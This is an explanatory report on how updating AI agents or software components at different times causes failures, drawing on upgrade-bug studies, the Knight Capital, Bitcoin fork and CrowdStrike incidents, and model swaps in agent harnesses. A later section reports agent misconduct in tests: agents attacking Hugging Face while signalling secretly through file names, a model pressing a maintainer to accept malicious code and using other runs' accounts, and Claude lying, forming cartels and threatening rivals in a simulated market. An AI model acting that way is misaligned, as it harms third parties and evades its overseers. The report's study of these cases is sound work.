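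*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to reduce flips by preserving the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its scores for the others, because a slight change to the model can erase a small gap. It reduced flips without lowering overall accuracy, but was tested only on image classification. *Beyond Learning* (2026) explores transplanting parts of a language model's inner layers to restore lost abilities without retraining.

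*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) is closer to a safety update. It trains a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many correct answers the model withdraws. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips when a system's search component is replaced with one that was trained separately and not retrained for compatibility. This resembles changing one member of a team, but the paper measures lost search performance, not harm.

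### Whether people recognise a bad update

People can correct for a bad update only if they notice it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, changed the face-recognition model behind a tool for identifying people in historical photographs without telling participants. They report that participants had trouble noticing such changes and formed conflicting theories about what the models did.

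Even people who know about an update may judge it badly. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

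When the new version was worse on average across 18 layouts, people who watched both versions on the layout where they had just corrected the agent chose the better version 42.0% of the time. People who watched a layout where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Watching the familiar layout was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that layout, but people could miss that it had become worse on others.

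Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* similarly advises app developers to run their prompts on both the old and new model versions and compare the outputs. The results of Solomon and colleagues suggest that developers updating a team should look for tasks where the old and new teams' results differ most, instead of replaying the task that prompted the update. Finding those tasks requires a reliable score, which the grid game had but many real teams lack.

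### What changes when the partner is a frozen agent

Marvin's human partners could adapt because they saw the result after every box. In the worked example, old habits cost the worker 3 cents a round. A worker who needed 20 rounds to relearn would lose about 60 cents in total. A partner that could not relearn would keep losing 3 cents a round for as long as it was used. A language model with frozen parameters might adjust within a conversation if it saw the results, but it could lose that adjustment when the next conversation began. The experiment therefore probably understates the lasting harm that a mismatch of the same size would cause with a frozen partner.

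People do not always adapt quickly. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes inertia from learning in how people revise their expectations of an AI. A doctor who learns months later whether a prediction was right has far less chance to adjust than a worker in a game. Software that calls an AI service cannot learn the service's new behavior at all. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of an updated image-recognition service causing errors in the programs that use it.

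The size of the effect doesn't carry over from the game to teams of agents, because the researchers chose the payments and where the new errors fell. Partners also rely on each other in different ways. A checker that has learned to skim the tasks its planner usually gets right is more vulnerable to this kind of update than one that reviews every task with equal care.

A compatibility score calculated for one agent can miss a broken convention. In the planner and checker example, the new planner would score 100% if it flagged every dangerous task that the old one did, even if the old checker couldn't read the flags. To catch this, the developer has to calculate the score from the team's results.

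Even that score can look reassuring, because it treats all errors alike. Assume that the team always handles harmless tasks correctly and that the mixed team stops no dangerous task the old team missed. The old team handles about 998.8 of 1,000 tasks correctly and the mixed team about 993.7, so the score is 99.5%. On dangerous tasks alone, it is 13.7/18.8, or 73%. A developer who wants one figure can weight each case by the harm an error would do:

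weighted C = (total weight of cases both teams get right) / (total weight of cases the old team got right)

If each dangerous task counts 100 times as much as a harmless one, the score falls to 82%. The same weights can go into the training penalty.

A developer who changes nothing scores 100% on compatibility, so a high score doesn't prove that an update is good. Echterhoff and colleagues argue for keeping even some of the old model's mistakes, because users may have learned to cope with them. If an AI always overestimates delivery times by ten minutes and its partner always subtracts ten, correcting only the AI makes the final estimate wrong. But the researchers warn that training a new model to match an old one could pass on the old model's biases, and they did not test whether it does.

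Penalising only new errors avoids copying answers known to be wrong, but it depends on accurate grading. If the old version passed some tests by reward hacking and the developer counted those passes as right answers, the penalty would push an honest new version back towards reward hacking. The developer needs to remove those cases before deciding which of the old version's answers to protect.

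## Field studies and case reports of software upgrades

Engineers have run old and new versions of ordinary software side by side for decades and recorded what went wrong. Unlike the experiments on agents, these records cover real upgrades and real losses. They are less informative about trained agents, because a program usually fails the same way every time, while a language model may misread a message only sometimes.

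### 123 failures in eight systems

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 failures that happen only during an upgrade. They left out bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version. The failures came from eight open-source systems that store or process data on many machines, called nodes. Cassandra, a database, had 44 of the failures, and HDFS, a file system, had 38. The rest were in HBase, Kafka, MapReduce, Mesos, YARN and ZooKeeper.

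The researchers searched the systems' public bug trackers for valid, resolved bugs. Before 2018, the title of a report had to contain the word "upgrade". After that, the word could appear anywhere in the report. They then drew cases at random, one from each system per round, and discarded those that did not fit the definition. At least two people analysed each failure independently.

Upgrade failures were unusually severe. Of the 123 upgrade failures, 82 (67%) affected all or most users. In an earlier study of similar systems, 24% of failures in general did. In 34 cases, the whole cluster of machines went down. Of the 112 failures with usable version information, 70 (63%) were missed by developers' pre-release tests and discovered only after the new version was out.

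About two thirds of the failures (77) happened because one version could not correctly handle data from the other. Most of the rest came from the upgrade procedure interfering with normal work. In one HDFS failure, a program waited 30 seconds for a machine to restart. That was long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade, so the program marked the machine as permanently bad.

In 60% of the 77 cases, the trouble lay in stored data, typically files left by the old version, so the two versions did not always have to be running at the same time. These cases are closer to a new model inheriting its predecessor's work history than to a model working with a partner that has not been updated. The other 40% involved network messages between old and new nodes, so only about a quarter of all 123 failures closely resemble an updated agent talking to an unchanged one. In 18 failures (16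 in the paper's table), the symptoms lasted only as long as the upgrade did, but every one of these affected all or most users.

In about a third of the 77 cases, the receiving version could read the data but misinterpreted it. For example, an older Kafka program sent a newer server a request with one time setting set to "default". The newer server interpreted this to mean that nothing would use the request's expiry time, so it left that field blank. Under the older version's rules, something did use the expiry time, and the system failed. Checking the message's format would not have caught this error.

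### One failure step by step

Cassandra's nodes share information through short messages called gossip, which include an identifier for the database's schema. In the failure recorded as CASSANDRA-4195, developers had changed the format of this identifier in a new version.

1. An operator starts a rolling upgrade, so one node has the new version and the others still have the old one.
2. The new node sends gossip containing an identifier in the new format.
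3. An old node accepts the message and begins to update its own schema.
4. The old node cannot read the new identifier, and gets stuck.
5. The other old nodes get stuck in the same way, and the whole cluster stops working.

The nodes that failed had not been upgraded. A cluster of only new nodes or only old nodes would have passed the same test. Two nodes with default settings are enough to reproduce the failure. The developers fixed it by having nodes check the sender's version and reject messages they cannot read. A team of agents can similarly hold any task whose flag the checker doesn't recognise.

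### What testing could have caught

A system with 20 versions has 190 possible pairs to test, but only 19 pairs of neighbouring versions. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 80% of the upgrade failures they studied could occur between neighbouring versions, and another 9% between versions two steps apart. No failure needed more than three nodes, and nearly 90% needed no special timing.

An upgrade test must use the right pair of versions and also perform the operation that fails. Cassandra's developers already had some upgrade tests, yet nearly 80% of its upgrade failures surfaced after release. The researchers built a tool that reuses a system's existing tests during upgrades. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, but reproduced only 5 of the 15 failures they tried from their own sample.

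### How often upgrades fail

The study doesn't measure how often upgrades fail, because bug trackers don't record the ones that go well. Upgrading would be very risky if the 123 failures came from 1,000 upgrades, but fairly safe if they came from a million. The true number is unknown, though Zhang and colleagues note that a large internet company may make thousands of deployments in a day.

Two other studies they cite also report only shares of failures, not the chance that an upgrade will fail. In one study, 7 of 198 randomly chosen failures were upgrade failures, and in the other, upgrades played a part in 16% of 597 cloud outages.

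The severity figures may also be too high. Users who solve a problem by going back to the old version may never report it, and people are probably more likely to put "upgrade" in a title when an upgrade has done obvious damage. The sample includes no commercial closed-source systems either.

### Bugs that remain in mature systems

These bugs persist even in software that has been used for years. In *UpFuzz*, Han, P C and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a new version mishandles data saved by the old one. They found 15 previously unknown bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six crash the cluster and four lose or corrupt data. Developers had confirmed eight of the 15.

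UpFuzz generates large numbers of random tests, a technique called fuzzing. A single upgrade takes tens of seconds or minutes, so UpFuzz first runs each test on the old version and checks the data about to be saved. It performs the upgrade only if the test seems promising, for example because the data has an unusual feature in a format that differs between the versions.

An older Cassandra bug shows why such failures are hard to find. Suppose a user deletes the last column of a table, and one of the table's rows ends exactly where a storage block ends. After an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0, the database fails to detect the end of that row, so a search for one row returns two. The database doesn't crash, and either condition alone is harmless. Han and colleagues identified 35 triggering conditions in 12 earlier failures, and 12 of those conditions mattered only in combination with others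 in the same data structure. A safety convention that matters only in a rare combination of circumstances would be just as easy to miss.

### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a staged rollout missed one server. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

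Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. It wrote new code for a trading programme that would start on 1 August, and used a flag to mark the orders that needed the new code. The same flag had previously started a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

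From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders to the market after the customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

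Installing the code in stages gave Knight no early warning, probably because flagged orders did not arrive until the programme began. But from about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag and now started Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an old version is safe only if the rest of the system is still compatible with it. If a developer updated both the planner and the checker and then restored only the old checker, dangerous tasks getting through would rise from 0.4 to 6.3 a day.

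The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. Knight could have prevented or reduced the loss with any of several simple measures, such as choosing a new flag, asking a second technician to check the servers, or setting the system to stop when it sent far more orders than it received.

### The Bitcoin split: a rule nobody had written down

Bitcoin has no central owner who can update everybody's software. Each participating computer checks new blocks of transactions and adds the valid ones to its copy of a shared chain. If there are two valid chains, computers follow the one with more computing work behind it.

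On 11 March 2013, a Bitcoin miner (someone who produces blocks) created a block with more transaction inputs than any before it. Version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software accepted the block, but many computers running older versions rejected it. BIP 50, *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (2013), by the developer Gavin Andresen, attributes the rejection to the older versions' database, which could lock only a limited number of items at once. The block exceeded that limit. Version 0.8 used a different database without it.

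The lock limit had therefore become an unwritten rule about which blocks were valid. Developers had successfully tested blocks of the maximum size, but nobody had considered that a smaller block might need more locks. When they replaced the database, they removed the rule without knowing it existed. Agents that form conventions in training face the same risk.

About 60% of the network's computing power was now extending a chain that older versions would never accept. Version 0.8 could accept either chain, so the network would reunite if the older versions' chain got ahead. The operators of two large mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush, went back to version 0.7 to help that chain get ahead, which lost them a significant amount of money. The split lasted 24 blocks, or about six hours, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013). During that time, at least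 one person spent the same money twice, apparently as an experiment.

Andresen points out that even a network running only version 0.7.2 could in theory have split, because the number of locks each computer needed depended on how it had arranged its files.

The developers then separated installing the software from changing the rule. Under the plan in *Fixes for 0.8.1 release* (2013), version 0.8.1 would accept only blocks compatible with older software until 15 May, and then drop that restriction. Users had two months to upgrade or adjust their old software, and CoinDesk's *Today is D-day for bitcoin miner upgrades* (2013) reminded them on the last day. A block that unpatched computers could not accept did not enter the chain until 16 August, and those computers then dropped off the network.

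### TCAS II: a mix designed to work

TCAS II is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. If two equipped aircraft come too close, their systems must coordinate which one climbs and which descends. In version 7.0, if both systems select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its selection. A fixed rule like this prevents both from switching direction over and over, as two robots meeting in a corridor can.

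EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains to pilots two known safety problems with version 7.0. The spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The system also failed to reverse its instructions in some cases where one aircraft did not follow them and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. This problem contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen. Version 7.1 changed the spoken instruction to "Level off, level off" and improved the reversals.

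European rules required version 7.1 of the TCAS II collision avoidance system on new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and on existing ones by 1 December 2015. Aircraft with different versions could therefore meet in flight for nearly four years. EUROCONTROL told pilots that the versions were compatible.

The US Federal Aviation Administration had sponsored tests of this question. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) analysed more than eight million simulated encounters, many of them designed to push the system to its limits. The table shows the number of encounters in which the new version changed the outcome. A near-collision means that the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

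| Encounter | Near-collisions that 7.1 prevented | New near-collisions with 7.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pilot ignores the instructions | 648 | 40 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots follow the instructions | 0 | 23 |

The new version was clearly better overall, but slightly worse when both pilots followed their instructions. Earlier tests had revealed a larger problem of this kind, and the designers had withdrawn the part of the update that caused it.

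Chludzinski also tested the older version paired with the newer one. Where one pilot ignored the instructions, the simulations covered both mixed pairings, with either the older or the newer system on that pilot's aircraft. In almost every type of encounter, the mixed pair's rate of near-collisions was between those of the two matched pairs or equal to them. The one exception was a mixed pair with a rate of 0.324%, against 0.303% for both matched pairs. The mix therefore added 0.021 percentage points, all from a single simulated encounter. These tests covered only low altitudes, where earlier work had found the most difficult cases. They are good evidence of compatibility, but the rates do not estimate the risk of real flights.

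Delaying the upgrade was still a risk, even though the two versions were compatible. EUROCONTROL urged the industry in July 2008 to move quickly to version 7.1 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009), but more than seven years later existing aircraft could still fly in Europe with version 7.0 and its known problems.

### CrowdStrike: millions of machines at once

On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the security software company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows machines around the world. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Han and colleagues report that about 8.5 million machines crashed.

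According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its main program, the sensor, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But updates to the rules that the sensor uses to detect attacks bypassed these stages. One such update crashed machines that had sensor version 7.11 or later and received it while it was available.

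The cause was also a mismatch between parts updated at different times. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new kind of rule was defined as having 21 inputs, but the installed sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules missed the error because it checked them as if the sensor supplied 21 inputs.

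Four earlier CrowdStrike rules of this kind had worked without trouble since March, but a good record with the first few updates did not prove that the parts were compatible. Updating every machine at the same time still produced a mixed-version system, because each machine combined new rules with a sensor installed earlier. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for rules, with checks between stages, and given customers more control.

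### Staggered or simultaneous

Staggering limits the damage from a bad update if somebody notices the problem in the first group and stops the rollout. If the first group at CrowdStrike had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. Updating everything together avoids the extra harm that old and new versions can cause by interacting. A rough way to compare these effects is that staggering reduces the expected harm if

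p · H · (1 − s) > m

where p is the chance that the update has a fault the first group would reveal in time, H is the harm if that fault reaches everyone, s is the share of systems in the first group, and m is the average extra harm from running mixed versions. Suppose one update in 1,000 had a fault as bad as CrowdStrike's. With a first group of 1%, staggering would prevent an average of about 8,400 crashes per update. It would be the better choice unless the mix itself caused more crashes than that. For separate computers that don't rely on one another's detection rules, m is probably close to zero.

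The case for staggering updates is therefore strongest when the updated systems work independently and faults are easy to see. Zhang and colleagues found that 70% of upgrade failures had obvious symptoms such as crashes, but a broken safety convention may have none. Suppose a developer gives 1% of the day's 1,000 tasks to the new planner and old checker. That pair would let a dangerous task through about once every 16 days, so the trial could run for two weeks without a visible failure. Planted test tasks would reveal the problem much faster, because about six of every 20 dangerous ones would get through.

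Staggering also keeps the old version running, which helps only if people can safely return to it. Rolling back worked for Bitcoin because version 0.8 could accept the older chain, but it made matters worse at Knight. In another Cassandra failure, the new version crashed on starting, after writing logs that the old version could not read, so the old version crashed too. A developer should test a rollback before relying on it, including with data that the new version has written.

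Updating everything together is better when a mismatch does serious harm and one owner can stop the whole system. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 43% of the failures could occur only during a rolling upgrade, so shutting everything down and restarting on the new version would have avoided them. The other 57% could happen even with a full shutdown, often because the new version still had to read old files. A full shutdown also interrupts the service, which may itself be dangerous.

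When systems have separate owners, it may be impossible to update them all at once. The aviation authorities made the versions compatible and tested pairs running different versions. Bitcoin's developers let people install the new software at different times and set one date for the new rule to take effect. Setting a single date avoids a long period of conflicting rules, but nobody uses the new rule before then, so there is no early warning of problems with it. This approach also depends on everyone having installed the update, and at Knight one missed server was enough to cause the loss.

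A developer who owns several separate teams of agents can update one whole team at a time. This provides much of the early warning of a gradual rollout and largely avoids having an old checker read a new planner's flags. As with keeping each task within one matched team, the protection is incomplete if the teams share files or memory.

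## What the record of deployed AI agents shows

Public records of ordinary software include many failures in which old and new versions were incompatible. No published incident report on deployed AI agents appears to identify this as a cause. That is weak evidence of safety, because few organisations deliberately connect agents, and those that do may not record enough to recognise a version mismatch. There is better evidence that changing the model in a working system can disrupt the software around it.

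### Who decides when an agent changes

The team that owns an agent chooses its instructions and tools, but the company that hosts the model decides how long each version stays available. Providers usually offer models under dated names, which each refer to one fixed version, and under aliases, such as names ending in "latest", which the provider can switch to a different version. An agent that uses an alias changes whenever the provider makes that switch. When Google introduced "latest" aliases for its Gemini Flash models in September 2025, it promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind them.

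Using a dated name only postpones an update, because providers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Suppose the old planner's model has 60 days left, and the checker belongs to another organisation whose next release is 120 days away. If the new planner can't write its flags in the old wording, the mixed team of new planner and old checker runs for 60 days and lets through about 300 more dangerous tasks than the old team would have.

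Retiring the old planner also limits testing, because the four-way comparison needs it. The developer has to run the pairings that include the old planner before the retirement date. Later, the developer can use saved messages to test whether a new checker reads the old planner's flags, but not to find out how the old planner would have replied to the new checker's questions.

A group that runs a model on its own machines avoids this deadline. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a research assistant that answers questions using a group's own collection of papers. Its live service ran on the model Qwen3.6 until 25 August 2026 and now runs on Qwen3.8, but the researchers kept the old model for tests.

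Outside organisations also decide when some agents are updated. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs every agent in a system when it doesn't. For example, its customer-service agent may be talking to a customer's own agent or AI browser, which somebody else updates. Many companies also buy ready-made agents from specialist suppliers, who may decide when those agents change.

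### When developers changed the model in a working system

As early as 2023, changes in the behaviour of hosted models caused trouble for programs that used them. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's answers to programming problems in March and June of that year. The share that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Removing the marks would have made many of the answers run.

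Munin had a similar problem in 2026. Its model works inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, directs its steps and interprets its output. Fischer and colleagues had developed the harness with Alibaba's Qwen models. When they first tested it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the system answered 46.7% of 199 biology questions correctly. After they repaired two faults, it answered 56.3% correctly.

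One fault was in the serving software, which added stray markers to about 3% of tool names and caused the model to make faulty calls. The other was in the scoring program, which accepted "Answer: A" in plain type but not in bold. The researchers don't report how much each repair contributed. The scoring fault made the new model look worse without affecting its answers, so a developer could have rejected the model for the wrong reason.

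The change from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 needed no changes to the harness. The table compares all three models in the repaired system.

| | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 86.9% | 87.4% | 56.3% |
| Questions declined | 6.5% | 7.5% | 34.2% |
| Claims traced to a passage the model had read | 62.7% | 54.0% | 39.2% |

The upgrade to Qwen3.8 made no clear difference to accuracy, since repeated runs of the same model can differ by 3.5 points. But the share of claims that a separate judging model could trace to a source fell by almost 9 points (95% interval about 4 to 14). The untraced claims may still be true, because the judge gives no credit to a claim that rests on several passages together. Still, a partner that relied on Munin to show its evidence would have had less evidence to check after the upgrade, and testing accuracy alone would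 not have shown this.

The gpt-oss model also sometimes ended its turn without writing a message, which could stall a partner agent waiting for an answer or a refusal. This happened in 20 turns during a test with 100 references to papers that don't exist.

All these changes replaced the one model that drives Munin, so they didn't create a team of old and new agents. The partners that weren't updated were ordinary programs that read the model's output, so Munin is good evidence about mismatched formats but much weaker evidence about conventions between agents.

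Tests can fall behind the systems they check. Fischer and colleagues first measured source-tracing with a tool list that predated two of the model's tools, so the judge never saw passages the model had read with them. In three runs on two models, the harness seemed barely better than a simple search. With a complete list, the improvement was 26 points for one model and 34 for the other. The same result on several models can therefore still come from a fault in the test they share.

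### Stronger models in specialised software

A stronger model can lower the score of an agent whose software was built around a weaker one. Fischer and colleagues summarise an example from AstaBench (2025), a set of scientific tasks from the Allen Institute for AI. Replacing OpenAI's o3 with the newer GPT-5 raised a general-purpose agent's score by about 3%, but three specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with the models they had been built around. The AstaBench researchers speculate that GPT-5's training had prepared it for the general-purpose agent's way of working.

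Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize MLE Agents*, found a milder version of the problem, which they call harness staleness. They ran an older and a newer DeepSeek model in four harnesses on 16 machine-learning competitions and counted how often each combination would have won a medal.

| Harness | Hours allowed | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own | 6 | 16.7% | 77.1% |
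| ScienceFlow | 24 | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | 6.3% | 37.5% |

The newer model did better than the older one in every harness. With the older model, ScienceFlow and MLEvolve beat DeepSeek's own harness, but with the newer model they fell behind it. On 16 tasks, one medal is worth about 6 points, so ScienceFlow's lead and later deficit, both 8.3 points, could easily be chance. MLEvolve's deficit of 27 points is less likely to be chance.

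Developers' advice is consistent with these results. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI recommends rewriting an agent's instruction files, skills and task prompts when its model changes. Anthropic advises removing instructions for checks that newer models already make on their own. This is sensible for an agent working alone, but in a team, an instruction that looks redundant may matter to a partner, as the reminder to check the workspace did for GPT-6 Astra's agents. The developer should therefore test the whole team after deleting an instruction.

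### How model generations differ as colleagues

Successive models can also share work differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game in a shared codebase. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many of them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

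In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

These were experiments, and they compared generations instead of putting them in the same team. Developers can still use them to identify specific habits to test before mixing versions. An Opus 4.8 agent that keeps to its own files may have no routine for dealing with an Opus 4.6 partner that edits them. A truce needed every agent's agreement, so one older agent might prevent it.

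### The incident record

In August 2026, Anderson reviewed three prominent cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In the first, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had secretly communicated through file names in a compromised internal system, and some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same.

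In the second case, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It also coordinated with agents in other test runs and used accounts those agents had created. In the third case, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

Anderson doesn't attribute any of these cases to a mismatch between versions. The explanations include agents imitating their peers, training that may have made them defer to other agents, and safeguards that examined each small task on its own. In the OpenAI case, Anderson worries mainly about similarity between agents, because when one copy of a model goes wrong, other copies are likely to follow. Outside investigations of that case were still under way, so the list of causes may change.

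The review does report one effect of a change in training, though in a simulated market. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, among other changes, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. An update meant to protect an agent from hostile agents can therefore make it treat other agents worse.

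Reid and colleagues describe a failure in a team that did mix models. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The failure began with an invented fact rather than an update, but it shows how a file can preserve an error, since replacing o3 would not have removed the file.

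### Why a mismatch could go unrecorded

Public databases would probably miss most mismatches between agents. Reid and colleagues note that the main AI incident databases record harms only once they become public, and that companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about them. No database collects the smaller failures that organisations find and fix internally. A planner and checker that let through five extra dangerous tasks a day might never appear in any of these databases.

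An organisation's own logs can also obscure the cause. If a log records an alias instead of a dated model name, it will not show when the provider replaces the model. When two organisations are involved, each may hold only part of the record. Reid and colleagues also describe failures in which a series of individually reasonable actions causes harm. In the planner example, the new planner flagged the dangerous tasks correctly, and the old checker stopped nearly all the tasks whose flags it recognised. An investigator who looked only at the missed tasks might conclude that the checker was poor and never ask what had changed in the planner.

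By the time anyone investigates, the provider may have retired the old model, so nobody can run the old pair again. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the exact version of every agent's model, instructions and tools with each task, then comparing the harm before and after each change. In the planner example, a rise from 1.2 to 6.3 missed tasks a day would be obvious within a week if someone were counting them.

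### What agent protocols check

Agents increasingly communicate through standard protocols that include version numbers. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents with tools and data. In the 2025 versions of MCP, the agent's software proposes a protocol version. The tool's server accepts it or offers another, and the agent's software disconnects if it can't use the version offered. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for communication between agents. In version 0.3, each agent publishes a card that lists the protocol version, the agent's version number, its skills and the formats it accepts.

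These checks help two programs avoid exchanging messages they can't read. They don't cover an agent's behavior, such as which tasks it flags, what words it uses or whether it ever withdraws a flag. The new planner and old checker could agree on every protocol setting and still let 6.3 dangerous tasks through each day.

A checker could use the version number on a planner's A2A card to refuse to work with any version it hasn't been tested with. But the planner's owner has to change that number, so the card may stay the same when a provider replaces the model behind an alias.

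Two agents can follow the same protocol and still disagree about what a field means. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Both agents process every field without an error. An update could cause the same problem between agents that used to agree if the new model reads dates differently from the old one.

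### Listed risks and observed harm

Guidance documents list many relevant risks, but listing a risk doesn't show that anyone has observed the harm. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, publishes a catalogue of threats to multi-agent systems. Its entry *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift* warns that providers may retrain or replace models, or change default settings, without telling customers. The entry cites no incidents and gives no estimate of frequency.

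Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compiled a much longer list in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats from a technical description of agent systems, had an expert review them, and arranged the results into 193 main items. They then scored 16 security frameworks on how well they covered each item. Coverage was worst for problems caused by agents behaving unpredictably, averaging 1.23, below the 2 that the researchers considered the minimum. The survey is useful for finding gaps in guidance, but its method can't show how often any of these threats leads to harm.

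Reid and colleagues list the main risk factors for multi-agent systems, and none is specifically about agents updated at different times. The closest is the risk that two organisations' agents use the same words with different meanings. They also observe that the agents in a system and the links between them may change after testing, which makes it hard to decide what a test should include.

### Controls, and the evidence for them

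The controls open to a developer depend on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- If one organisation governs every agent, it can test the whole system after each change, deliberately feed faulty messages from one agent to another, and save earlier states to return to.
- If several organisations work under shared rules, they can agree on the meaning of important terms and test their agents together. The rules could also require notice before anyone changes a model.
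- In open environments, where no shared rules apply, an organisation can only limit what its own agents may do and treat every outside agent as untrusted.

Reid and colleagues offer these as options that could work in principle, and the evidence for them is uneven. For example, they recommend fixed formats for messages between agents and cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination. The study shows that poor coordination is common, but not how much of it a fixed format would prevent.

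FINOS recommends recording and pinning exact model versions, and retesting agents and complete workflows after any important change. The instructions, tools and default settings around a pinned model can still change.

Munin provides some direct evidence for retesting. Its full test set takes one night per model. During development, one of the tests showed that a harness upgrade had improved how often Munin correctly declined questions about missing papers, from 20% to 67%. The same test would have shown a similar drop just as clearly. Fischer and colleagues caution that the tests' pass marks are provisional and that nobody has yet shown that they predict how well the system works in use.

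Munin also checks for mismatched versions of its encoder, the model that turns text into lists of numbers so that Munin can find papers. If a developer installs a new encoder but keeps the lists made by the old one, searches return wrong or empty results without any error message. Munin does not start unless the new encoder's lists are the same size as the stored ones. A different encoder that produces lists of the same size could still pass this check, so the developer also needs to compare version names.

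Limits enforced by ordinary software may survive a change of model better than instructions do. Fischer and colleagues twice tried to control Munin's tool use by changing its instructions. One change raised the typical number of tool calls from 10.5 to 20.5 without improving accuracy, and the effect of the other reversed within two runs. A counter that stopped the model after 30 calls cut the maximum from 43 to 31, with no clear loss in how well answers matched their sources. The same counter would apply to any model installed later, although a new model might need more calls for the same work.

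The common recommendation to use different models within a team is in tension with the others. Reid and colleagues recommend it because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. They cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Anderson likewise suggests that an agent's monitor should come from a different family of models. Using different models makes a checker more likely to catch its planner's errors, but it also means that two providers can change or retire models on separate dates, so the developer has to retest the pair whenever either provider makes a change.
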